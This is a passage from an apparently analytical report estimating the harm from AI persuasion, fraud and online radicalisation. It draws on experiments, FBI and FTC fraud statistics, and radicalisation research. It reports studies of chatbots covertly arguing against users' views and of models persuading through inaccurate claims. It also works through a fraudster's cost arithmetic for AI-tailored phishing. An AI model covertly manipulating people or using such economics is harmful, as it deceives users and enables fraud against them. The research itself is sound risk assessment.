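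Personal information added very little, at most a point with any of the three methods the researchers tried. All three used a person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and two also used nine facts such as age and party. One likely explanation is that a chatbot already adapts to what each person says in conversation, so it doesn't need background information about them. If so, tailoring should help more in a single email than in a conversation, which fits the large gain in the phishing experiment.

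Appeals to personal values don't seem to do better than facts either. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. An AI addressed each person's specific claim, using an approach tailored either to information or to the person's values. Both approaches reduced belief, with no significant difference between them.

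The 2025 political experiments tailored messages using opinions and demographic facts, so they don't measure what a good personality profile would add. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on the effects of personalised chatbots, describes work by Matz and colleagues that matched messages to people's psychological profiles in marketing, health and politics.

The best predictor of persuasion was how many factual claims a model made. Each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more movement in opinion, although the claims didn't have to be true. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the effect of falsehood directly with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy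 theory. Models substantially raised or lowered belief in the theory, depending on which side they argued. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. An operator who is willing to lie therefore has an advantage over an honest one when the facts don't support their position.

How much a chatbot persuades people also depends on the subject of the conversation. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an election experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports on experiments in four countries in which opposition voters often moved by 10 points or more. An estimate from one country or issue can therefore be badly wrong for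 another, even if the chatbot is equally skilled.

### AI against expert persuaders

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 which found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. Newer models have become more persuasive than people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with five groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. Most of them returned for a second round after two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

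| Persuader | Points moved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coached, world-class debaters moved people about twice as far as ordinary people did, so human skill does matter. But two ordinary conversations would then have about the same effect as one with a world-class debater, and there are far more than two ordinary people for every such debater. No individual human's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

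The AI's lead came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage may shrink where long, instant replies would look suspicious, as they probably would in a romance scam.

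The team also tested whether the AI's lead extended to real donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour and a typical conversation took ten minutes, so each conversation cost about £23 in pay. In this case the AI was both more persuasive and much cheaper.

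Most of the effect on opinions faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations was also gone after about four and a half months. For an operator who wants one payment or one vote, the immediate effect is the one that matters, provided the conversation happens at the right moment. Changing someone's politics would take repeated contact, and the researchers didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

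### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested one form of repeated contact by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

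The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. On the researchers' finer scale, the ratio was smaller, but the open conversation's effect was still about 11 times as large (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations).

The result is evidence against the fear, which Barnes described in 2021, that a familiar assistant could gradually change its users' minds, but it isn't a full test. Most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, so the covert bot may have had few chances to make its case. Eight weeks with an assistant is also very different from months with a companion that someone loves. And since opinion shifts fade, part of the gap may be due to the open conversation coming at the end.

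Velez and colleagues conclude instead that a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Survey experiments pay people to have one, so they probably overstate the danger. A bot that can argue only with willing people may persuade very few, however skilled it is.

### How much people differ

Targeting is worthwhile only if some people are much easier to persuade than others and the campaign can tell who they are. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. A campaign that talked only to opponents would therefore get about 1.6 times as much movement from each conversation. If finding them made each conversation more than 1.6 times as expensive, the campaign would do better to talk to everyone. Part of the difference comes from the limit of the rating scale,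 because someone who already rates their agreement at 90 can rise by only 10 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2026 comparison with experts. They divided participants by 14 characteristics, such as demographics, politics and psychology, into 49 overlapping groups. The AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across the groups and was statistically significant in 45 of them. Only people's initial opinion and how much they knew about the issue clearly affected the lead. These figures measure the AI's advantage over humans, not its total effect, but they show no sign of a small group on whom skill works far better than on everyone else.

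Older research on advertising found something similar. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), whom Hackenburg and colleagues cite, concluded from 59 experiments that the effects of political advertisements are "small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver".

Targeting can matter far more in fraud than in political persuasion. If only 1 person in 10,000 is a viable target and everyone else yields nothing, a perfect list of targets makes each contact 10,000 times as productive. Fraudsters therefore had good reason to buy Epsilon's lists, but a political campaign that gains a factor of 1.6 from targeting has much less reason to pay for data.

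Averages can hide large differences between individuals. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest didn't move. Some evidence suggests that effects are uneven. Hopkins and colleagues found that the people who most firmly believed in election fraud moved the most, and Costello and colleagues found that arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of belief than arguing for it. But a campaign can choose its targets only by traits it can see, so it can't exploit hidden differences at the start. It could exploit them later by continuing to talk to the people whose replies showed that they were moving, as scam compounds do.

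All of these experiments concern opinions that many people hold loosely or would discuss with a stranger. They don't show that people are equally easy to draw into violence. The few who might act could differ greatly from everyone else.

### How many weak contacts equal one strong one

The phishing experiment is the best basis for a break-even calculation because it provides both success rates and costs. A tailored AI email gets a click 53.8% of the time and a generic one 11.5% of the time, so 4.7 generic emails produce as many clicks as one tailored email. At one cent each, those generic emails cost 4.7 cents, compared with five cents for the tailored email, so the two methods cost almost the same per click.

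Before AI, tailoring emails by hand cost about 24 times as much per click as sending generic ones. At half an hour per email and $2.25 an hour, a personal email from a human expert costs about $1.14, while enough generic emails to produce the same number of clicks cost less than five cents. The AI's emails were no more effective than the experts', but they removed nearly all of that cost disadvantage.

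The result is close enough that small changes could reverse it. If someone spends a minute supervising each AI email, the cost rises to nearly nine cents and generic mail is clearly cheaper. Tailored mail is much cheaper if the true ratio of click rates is 14, the top of the plausible range.

It also matters whether the fraudster is short of money or of people. With a fixed budget and unlimited addresses, the two methods do about equally well, because their cost per click is about the same. Suppose instead that the fraudster has a list of only 10,000 people, and each click is worth $3.20, as Heiding and colleagues' median figures imply. Generic emails to the whole list would make about $3,600, and tailored ones about $16,700. The fraudster can't make up the difference by sending 4.7 times as many generic emails, because everyone on the list has already received one. Cheap tailoring therefore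 adds most to the danger for small groups, such as the employees of one company or the members of one church.

The other experiments give the following ratios.

| Stronger method | Weaker method | Weak contacts per strong one |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored AI email | Generic email | 4.7 |
| AI fundraiser | Professional fundraiser | 3.2 |
| AI partner for a week | Human partner for a week | 2.5 |
| AI in a policy debate | Professional canvasser | 1.9 |
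| AI conversation | Single AI-written message | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| AI with personal information | The same AI without it | about 1.05 |
| One open conversation | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 11 to 21 |

All the ratios are below five except the one in the last row, where the covert bot may seldom have had a chance to argue. In the earlier cost example, a human conversation cost $20 and a bot's cost 20 cents, so the human would have to be more than 100 times as persuasive per conversation to be better value. No measured difference in skill comes close to that. So an operator who can reach new people cheaply usually gains more by adding contacts than by improving each one.

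This reasoning fails if the weak method never works, because more contacts can't make up for a success rate of zero. Ten million emails might produce thousands of stolen passwords without persuading one person to sell their house and send the proceeds to a stranger. The experiments asked people to click a link, install an app, give away part of a £1 bonus or move a slider on a survey, so they can't show how large a request has to be before only a skilled persuader can succeed.

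## Counting fraud victims and their losses

People who lose their savings to fraud appear in crime statistics only if they report it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints of online crime made by the public and businesses to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database. Its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), puts the 2025 total at 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI.

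### What each kind of fraud takes

The table shows the FBI's figures for seven kinds of fraud. The last column divides losses by complaints.

| Fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Goods or payment never sent | 56,478 | $503 million | $8,900 |
| Posing as the government | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
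| Romance and confidence | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |

Phishing is the clearest example of mass contact. *Business email compromise*, in which a fraudster poses as a company's executive or supplier to redirect a payment, is the clearest example of targeted fraud. It led to about an eighth as many complaints as phishing but took 14 times as much money, so the average loss per complaint was more than 100 times as large.

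Part of that gap arises because the FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, so a phishing email that led to a large theft may appear under another heading. Many phishing complainants also seem to have lost nothing. *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026), which analyses 1,376 complaints to the website Fraud.org, gives a median phishing loss of $2,060. The FBI's average is only about half that, even though a few large losses normally pull an average above the median. This makes sense if the FBI's average includes many people who lost no money.

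Most of the money is lost to frauds that combine mass and targeted persuasion. Victims lost $11.7 billion to investment, romance and technical support fraud, 3.6 times as much as to phishing and business email compromise combined. In cryptocurrency investment scams, for example, the FBI describes mass contact followed by long manipulation, the same sequence as in the scam compounds. If a comparison assigned all $8.6 billion of investment losses to either mass or targeted persuasion, that choice alone would decide the result.

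The statistics are even less informative about AI. The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it mentions AI, and 22,364 complaints did, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Only $30 million of the $3 billion lost to business email compromise was labelled AI-related. But someone who spent two months writing to a chatbot they took for a person would have no reason to mention AI, and the FBI notes that many victims don't realise how much AI was involved.

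### From complaints to victim density

Complaints are a starting point for estimating victim density, the share of people who are viable targets. The 72,984 complaints of investment fraud are about one for every 4,700 Americans. But the FTC cites research by Keith Anderson which found that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If the same share of investment fraud victims complained to the FBI, there would be about 1.5 million investment fraud victims, or 1 in 220 Americans.

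The corrected number of victims could be too high, because someone who loses $118,500 has more reason to complain than someone who loses $50. It could also be too low, because the 4.8% covers complaints to any agency, and only some of those reach the FBI.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) makes a smaller correction, multiplying the FBI's losses by about seven. Multiplying the number of complaints by the same factor would make about 1 American in 660 a victim of investment fraud.

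Victims are also only some of the viable targets, because others never met a fraudster or met one too clumsy to convince them. If investment fraudsters reached a tenth of the viable targets in 2025 and succeeded with all of them, the density of viable targets would be ten times the share of people who became victims.

FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis* cites an estimate that scammers tried to defraud nearly 75% of Americans and succeeded with about 15 million in 2025. That is about 1 person in 23, but it covers all frauds together, so the rate for any one kind would be much lower.

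Surveys of the general population reach people who never file a complaint, but their results depend on what counts as fraud. Anderson's earlier survey for the FTC, *Consumer Fraud in the United States, 2011* (2013), estimated that 25.6 million American adults had been victims in a year. The largest group, 5.1 million people, had bought fraudulent weight-loss products. An assessor who wanted to know how many people a chatbot could talk into sending money would exclude most of this group.

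Surveys can also badly overcount rare frauds. Suppose 50 people in a sample of 10,000 have really lost money to a certain fraud, and 1% of the others wrongly say that they have, perhaps because they misunderstand the question or remember something from three years ago. The survey would count about 150 victims, three times the true number. Even if half of the real victims were too ashamed to admit it, the survey would still count about 125.

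### Different counts of the same fraud

British figures for romance fraud differ widely by source. Decision Marketing's *Wrecking ball* gives police figures of 9,449 reports and £106 million in losses for the 2024/25 financial year, an average of £11,222 per report. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted about 3,000 cases and £20.5 million in losses in the first half of 2025, according to FStech's *Money sent to romance scammers jumps 37% in 2025, finds TSB*. That is about £6,800 per case and a yearly rate of £41 million. Victims who go to the police may have lost more than those who only tell their bank, and some money leaves as cash or gift cards, which banks don't count as transfers to a scammer.

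FStech also reports that victims at the bank TSB make an average of 11 payments per case. Counting each payment as a separate victim would give 11 times the true number of victims and make the average loss per victim look one-eleventh of its true size.

American agencies' figures differ just as widely. The FBI counted $7.7 billion in losses among people aged 60 and over in 2025, while the FTC counted $3 billion, according to *Older Americans Are Losing Billions to Scammers* (Prada, 2026). In *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress on behalf of its audit office that federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and no government-wide estimate.

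News reports can also confuse the average loss per victim with the average loss per person. IBTimes UK's *Think You're Too Smart to Be Scammed?* (2026) ran under two headlines, one giving £443 as the average loss for fraud victims and the other giving it as the loss for the average Briton. If all 55 million adults lost that much on average, the national loss would be £24 billion a year. If only victims did, and 1 adult in 10 is a victim, it would be £2.4 billion.

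### A few large losses

Fraud losses are very uneven. The FTC received over a million reports about impostors in 2025, with losses of more than $3.5 billion. About four in five of the people reporting lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700 (Quartz, 2026). Dividing $3.5 billion by the roughly 200,000 who lost money gives an average of $17,500, or 25 times the median. The average is the right figure for the harm formula, though the median better describes a typical victim's loss.

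Median and average losses are easy to confuse. The FTC's testimony gives an "average individual loss" of over $10,000 for investment scams, but this is probably a median, since the FBI's average for investment fraud is more than ten times as high.

Uneven losses make it hard to correct for under-reporting. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* reports that the FTC estimated the true losses for that year at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method. One assumption can produce such a gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 people report losing $500 each and 1,000 report losing $200,000 each, for a total of $250 million.

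| (invented figures) | True victims | True losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 victim in 20 reports, whatever the loss | 2.02 million | $5 billion |
| 1 in 20 reports a small loss, 1 in 2 a large one | 2.00 million | $1.4 billion |

The number of victims hardly changes, but the total loss differs more than threefold. A rough reporting rate is therefore enough to estimate victim density, but estimating total losses requires knowing how often the people who lost the most report it. For this reason, the largest published totals call for particular caution. The FTC's highest estimate of what all consumers lost in 2024 is $195.9 billion, about 16 times the losses they reported.

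Surveys don't solve this problem, because each respondent stands for many other people. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley pointed out that if one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, the estimate for a population of 200 million rises by $10 billion. The claim may be a typing error or a boast. Such errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

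Surveys can also mislead when everyone answers honestly. Suppose 1 person in 20 loses $300 a year to fraud and 1 in 2,000 loses $200,000, so the true average is $115 per person. A survey of 2,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody with a large loss, and would then typically estimate $15. It has a 26% chance of including two or more such people, and would then estimate at least $215. Two well-run surveys in successive years could show losses rising 14-fold when nothing had changed. Larger samples reduce this error only slowly. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Fraud's Loyalty Tax* surveyed 9,524 American consumers, and at these rates a sample of that size would include only about five people with large losses.

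### Who loses the money

The bank Lloyds found that its customers aged 18 to 24 reported 59% more romance scams in the year to August 2026 than in the previous 12 months, according to Hits Radio's *Surge in reports of romance scams among Gen Z*. Reports from customers of all ages rose by 24%. But over-65s lost 55% of the money, and people aged 75 to 84 had the highest average loss, at £9,051.

Reports rose by 24%, while the average loss for all ages fell by 20% to £4,078. There were therefore more victims, but the total amount lost hardly changed (1.24 × 0.80 = 0.99).

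The rise among young people may not last. A year earlier, the same bank had found a 52% rise among victims over 55, according to The Independent's *The romance scam signs to look out for*. A percentage also doesn't show how many victims there were, since an increase from 100 to 159 and one from 10,000 to 15,900 are both 59%.

In the FBI's data, people aged 60 and over filed 20% of complaints and suffered 37% of losses. They lost $38,500 per complaint on average, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Most of this difference could come from older people having more savings to lose, rather than being easier to deceive. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, they filed only about 1.6 times as many complaints per person as people in their twenties, but lost eight times as much per complaint ($202,000 against $25,400).

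Age matters more in some frauds than in others. Prada quotes the FTC's finding that older people are more than four times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to fake technical support, and just over twice as likely to report losing it to a prize scam.

In *Correlates of Susceptibility to Scams in Older Adults Without Dementia* (2014), James, Boyle and Bennett studied 639 older people and found that those more susceptible to scams tended to have lower cognitive function, poorer psychological well-being and less social support. The links with cognition and well-being remained after they adjusted for the other factors, but the link with social support was less clear. This is only indirect evidence about loneliness, and the researchers measured susceptibility with a short questionnaire rather than by actual losses.

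In Anderson's 2011 survey, people who had recently been through a serious misfortune, such as a divorce, a death in the family or the loss of a job, were more likely to have been victims of fraud. A survey taken at one time can't establish that the misfortune made them vulnerable, but the result is a reason to look at people's circumstances as well as their character.

### Lasting trait or passing state

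If 1% of people would fall for a fraud today, they might be the same people who would fall for it next year, or everyone might be vulnerable about 1% of the time. A single campaign catches 1% of people in either case, so its results can't show which is true. Repeated campaigns would have very different results in the two cases.

| Contacts in a year | Caught if vulnerability is a lasting trait | Caught if it is a brief state |
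|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 12, one a month | 1% | 11% |
| 52, one a week | 1% | 41% |

The last column is an upper limit because it assumes that people learn nothing from earlier attempts and that their vulnerability at each contact is independent of their vulnerability at earlier ones. If a bad spell lasts three months, 12 weekly messages mostly reach the same vulnerable people.

If people are vulnerable to fraud only for short periods, a cheap bot has an advantage over a skilled team that approaches each person once, because the bot can keep contacting everyone until it happens to reach them at a bad time. A list of vulnerable people also becomes less useful as their circumstances change. If the periods were extremely short, the people on last year's list would be no easier to defraud than anyone else.

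There is evidence that some people are persistently more vulnerable to fraud than others. Students' scores on a gullibility questionnaire from George and colleagues predicted who would click on a phishing link six weeks later, so some of the difference between people lasts at least that long. Some mail-fraud victims also paid one of Epsilon's clients over 20 times, which would be almost impossible if each letter fooled a new random 1% of recipients. But fraudsters buy the names of people who have paid before, so some repeat victims may just receive more letters.

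Being defrauded can leave someone vulnerable to another fraud. In 2025, the FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams, in which someone offers to get lost money back. The reported losses were $1.4 billion, although this may include money lost in the original fraud. Someone who has just lost their savings has an urgent reason to believe the offer, even if they are normally careful.

Repeated payments within one fraud may result from a single deception. Lloyds Bank's *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* describes a woman who bought gold eight times over five months for a fake police officer and lost £188,000. She may have acted on the same false belief each time.

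The speed of the fraud probably determines which kind of vulnerability matters. PYMNTS Intelligence found that some scammers get their money within an hour of making contact, while others court their victims for weeks. A fast fraud needs only an hour of panic or distraction, but a slow one needs someone who stays receptive for weeks and doesn't mention the new friend to a sceptical relative. Repeated contact from cheap bots should therefore add most to fast frauds, such as fake bank alerts.

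### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance says the attack began in June. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the hackers used a sham job interview and a tampered software tool to reach engineers' computers. In September and October they extended their access to the systems of Binance's wallet developers, and then took the money within minutes. Betz's *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (2026) reports that an internal AI tool also played a part.

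The hackers used persuasion to get in, but most of the work that followed was technical, and they didn't persuade any Binance employee to send them the $6.3 billion. In an investment scam, by contrast, the victim makes the payment, so the whole loss depends on what they believe. It makes little sense to assign, say, 10% of the Binance loss to the interview. If the attack would have failed without the interview, stopping the interview would have prevented the whole loss, and so would stopping any other step that the hackers couldn't replace.

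Including the Binance theft can reverse a comparison of totals. Suppose business email compromise and investment fraud take the same amounts in 2026 as in 2025. Without the theft, investment fraud takes $8.6 billion, nearly three times the $3.0 billion taken by targeted persuasion. Counting the theft as targeted persuasion raises the targeted total to $9.3 billion, which is more than investment fraud. A fraud with the same average loss per victim as phishing in the FBI's data would need about 5.6 million complaints to match the Binance theft.

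Averaging over several years makes the comparison less erratic. The FBI attributed a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 to North Korea. If both thefts counted in full, they would add an average of $3.9 billion a year over 2025 and 2026, bringing the targeted total to $6.9 billion, again below investment fraud. Two events are still far too few to predict the next two years, which might bring a larger theft or none on this scale.

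The victims also differ. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), Binance says it has replenished 98% of the affected assets, so its customers may lose little. Older Americans reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, in about 200,000 complaints, and many of them can't earn the money back.

A bank that wants to protect its private customers should therefore leave the Binance theft out of its comparison, but an exchange should weigh it heavily, because one deceived employee can give thieves access to everyone's money. As with recruitment to violence, the exchange needs to know the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If hackers approach 500 employees and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deceived, that chance is 39%.

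## Estimating how many people online propaganda can radicalise

The word *radicalisation* covers both extremist belief and extremist violence, but Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, report that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever turn to violence. Estimates of how many people a propagandist could radicalise should therefore treat belief and violence separately.

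### How many people think violence is justified

Estimates of how many Americans supported political violence in 2025 range from 1% to 36%, mostly because pollsters asked about different things. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 8,248 adults in May and June, which defined violence as physical force that could cause pain or injury. PRRI's *Political Violence in America* reports a December poll. Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) covers the week after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September.

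| View | Share of Americans | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Violence is usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims | 35.6% | Wintemute and colleagues |
| Patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country | 20% | PRRI |
| The same statement, counting only strong agreement | 5.9% | Wintemute and colleagues |
| Killing a political opponent who is a clear danger to the country is justified | 5% | PRRI |
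| Very or completely willing to use violence for or against the government's enforcement of its policies | 2–3% | Wintemute and colleagues |
| Supports murder for partisan reasons | 1% | Polarization Research Lab |

The top figure is high partly because it includes anyone who accepts violence for even one aim, such as stopping police violence, from a long list. In the 2024 round of the same survey, 26.2% accepted it for at least one of 17 aims, and counting three more aims raised the figure to 32.3%. Estimates also depend on how strongly people must agree to be counted. Besides the 5.9% who agreed strongly that patriots might have to use violence, another 18.1% agreed somewhat.

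People may also reject violence in general but accept it against someone they hate. Good Authority's *Here’s new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) describes a study by Clifford, Lopez and Lothamer, who asked people to name the person doing the most harm to America and then asked about ten hostile acts against that person, ranging from cursing in their face to killing them. Nearly everyone named Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Only about 30% rejected all ten acts, but the other 70% don't necessarily support violence, since the list included cursing.

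Very low figures are unreliable because some people answer carelessly. If 2% of respondents tick boxes at random, and two of the five possible answers count as support, those respondents alone would produce 0.8% support, nearly as much as the lowest figure in the table. Answers can also change quickly. Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence* reports that support for partisan murder was around 3% in the weeks before Kirk's death and 1% in the weeks after. Some people may have changed their minds when they saw a real murder, or become less willing to admit what they thought.

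### How many people commit violence

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* counts 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025. Attackers completed 22, the authorities foiled 20, and three failed. Six people died. Police arrested 486 people for terrorist offences, but only 30 on suspicion of committing an attack and 66 on suspicion of planning or preparing one. The others faced accusations such as spreading propaganda or belonging to a terrorist organisation.

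The EU has about 450 million people, so police arrested about 1 person in 15 million for committing an attack, 1 in 4.7 million for committing or preparing one, and 1 in 930,000 for any terrorist offence. The word "attack" also covers very different acts. Left-wing and anarchist groups accounted for 12 of the 45 attacks, which were mostly against buildings or vehicles and injured nobody.

Europol's figures follow each country's legal definition of terrorism, and a change in the law can greatly change such a count. Circuit Magazine (2026), a trade newsletter, reports that terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain rose from 238 in the year to March 2025 to 3,061 in the year to March 2026. Of the later arrests, 2,819 concerned support for Palestine Action, a protest group that the government banned in July 2025. The other 242 nearly matched the previous year's total, so the 13-fold rise would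 mislead an assessor who used arrests to measure violent extremism.

A rough calculation shows how few supporters of political violence turn to it themselves. If 1% of the EU's roughly 360 million adults supported political murder, as in the lowest American estimate, that would be 3.6 million people, or 37,500 for each of the 96 people police arrested for committing or preparing an attack. If new supporters were as likely to act as existing ones, a campaign that created a million of them would add about 27 such arrests a year. A campaign that created no new supporters but doubled the chance that existing ones acted would add 96.

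### What makes someone susceptible

Wolfowicz and colleagues' 2021 review pools 127 studies from 20 countries, most of them surveys taken at a single point in time. It covers 101 traits and experiences that might be linked to radical beliefs and 33 that might be linked to radical violence. The reviewers measured each link with a correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Most of the links were small, a few reached 0.30, and the largest was 0.63.

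Psychological traits and the factors that predict ordinary crime were among the strongest predictors of radicalisation, while age, income and education were among the weakest. Studies of unemployment, a traditional explanation for terrorism, have produced contradictory results. Some found it more common among violent extremists than in the general population, but a comparison of Palestinian terrorists with other Palestinians found that 90% of the terrorists had full-time jobs, compared with 60% of the population.

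A measurable trait that has a correlation of 0.30 with extremism would help a recruiter only modestly. If both follow bell curves, the tenth of the population scoring highest on the trait would include about 39% of the most extreme 1 in 1,000 people. A recruiter who approached only that tenth would find such people about four times as often as one who approached everyone, but they would still make up only 1 in 260 of those approached.

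Officials who try to identify future extremists face the same difficulty. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that officials often make it worse by giving every risk factor equal weight. A checklist that gives youth as much weight as a history of violence will flag many harmless young people.

### Propaganda and the people who look for it

A later review focused on media, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022), found four experiments and 49 observational studies, most of low quality. The table shows the average correlations in the observational studies.

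| Kind of exposure | With radical beliefs | With radical violence |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 | not available |
| Seeing radical content online | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Posting or engaging with it | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Exposure to radical content online has one of the stronger known links with radical violence, but a correlation of 0.24 is still modest. If exposure and belief both followed bell curves, 58% of people with above-average exposure would hold more radical beliefs than average, compared with 42% of everyone else.

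The correlation could also arise if the material persuaded nobody. In a hypothetical population of 10,000, 100 people already hold extremist beliefs, and extremist videos change no one's mind. Half of those 100 watch the videos, and so do 1% of the others, out of curiosity or by accident. That makes 149 viewers, of whom 50 (34%) are extremists, compared with 0.5% of non-viewers. Viewers are 66 times as likely to be extremists, and the correlation is 0.40, higher than any in the table.

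Low self-control may also explain part of the link. It is one of the most important predictors of radicalisation, and it also seems to make people spend more time online and come across more radical material. In research on media and aggression, controlling for such differences between people has cut some estimates roughly in half.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees the material. In the four experiments in the review, a single exposure raised radical beliefs by 0.08 standard deviations on average. The plausible range runs from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.19, so the true effect could be zero. A single exposure is also a poor test of the effect of watching propaganda every night for a year.

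### Who watches extremist videos

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and West, 2019) seemed to confirm critics' fears that YouTube's recommendations were leading ordinary viewers towards extremism. The study analysed more than 72 million comments on 349 channels and found that users consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. A large share of commenters on white nationalist and similar "alt-right" channels had earlier commented on milder ones.

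We can't estimate how many viewers of milder channels become extremists just from the share of commenters on extreme channels who started on milder ones. Suppose 10,000 people comment on the milder channels and 100 on the extreme ones, and 60 of those 100 started on the milder channels. Most of the commenters on the extreme channels then moved there from milder ones, but only 0.6% of the commenters on the milder channels made that move.

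Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 to track movement into and out of far-right viewing. In a typical month, about 1 user in 2,000 watched mainly far-right political channels. Some researchers suspected that "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive movements, were a gateway to the far right. Of the people who mainly watched these channels, 2% had moved to mainly far-right viewing by the following month, while 6% of the far-right viewers had moved the other way.

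Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no trend towards more far-right videos as a YouTube viewing session went on, though such a trend should appear if recommendations were drawing people in. About 36% of far-right views came straight after another YouTube video, and 41% came from outside websites. People who favoured far-right channels were three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that they already liked such material.

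The far-right audience became more engaged. Far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, while their number of viewers fell slightly. People who watched at least four far-right videos in one session later watched about 30 seconds more of them a day than similar people who hadn't. But the researchers warn that a growing interest in far-right content could explain both the session and the later viewing.

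The best way to separate persuasion from existing sympathy is to measure people's attitudes before they watch. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 people in the second half of 2020, most of whom had answered survey questions in 2018 on hostility to women and resentment of Black Americans. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested political advertising.) Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. The model's predicted viewing rose from about five seconds a week for people with the lowest hostility to women to 51 minutes for those with the highest.

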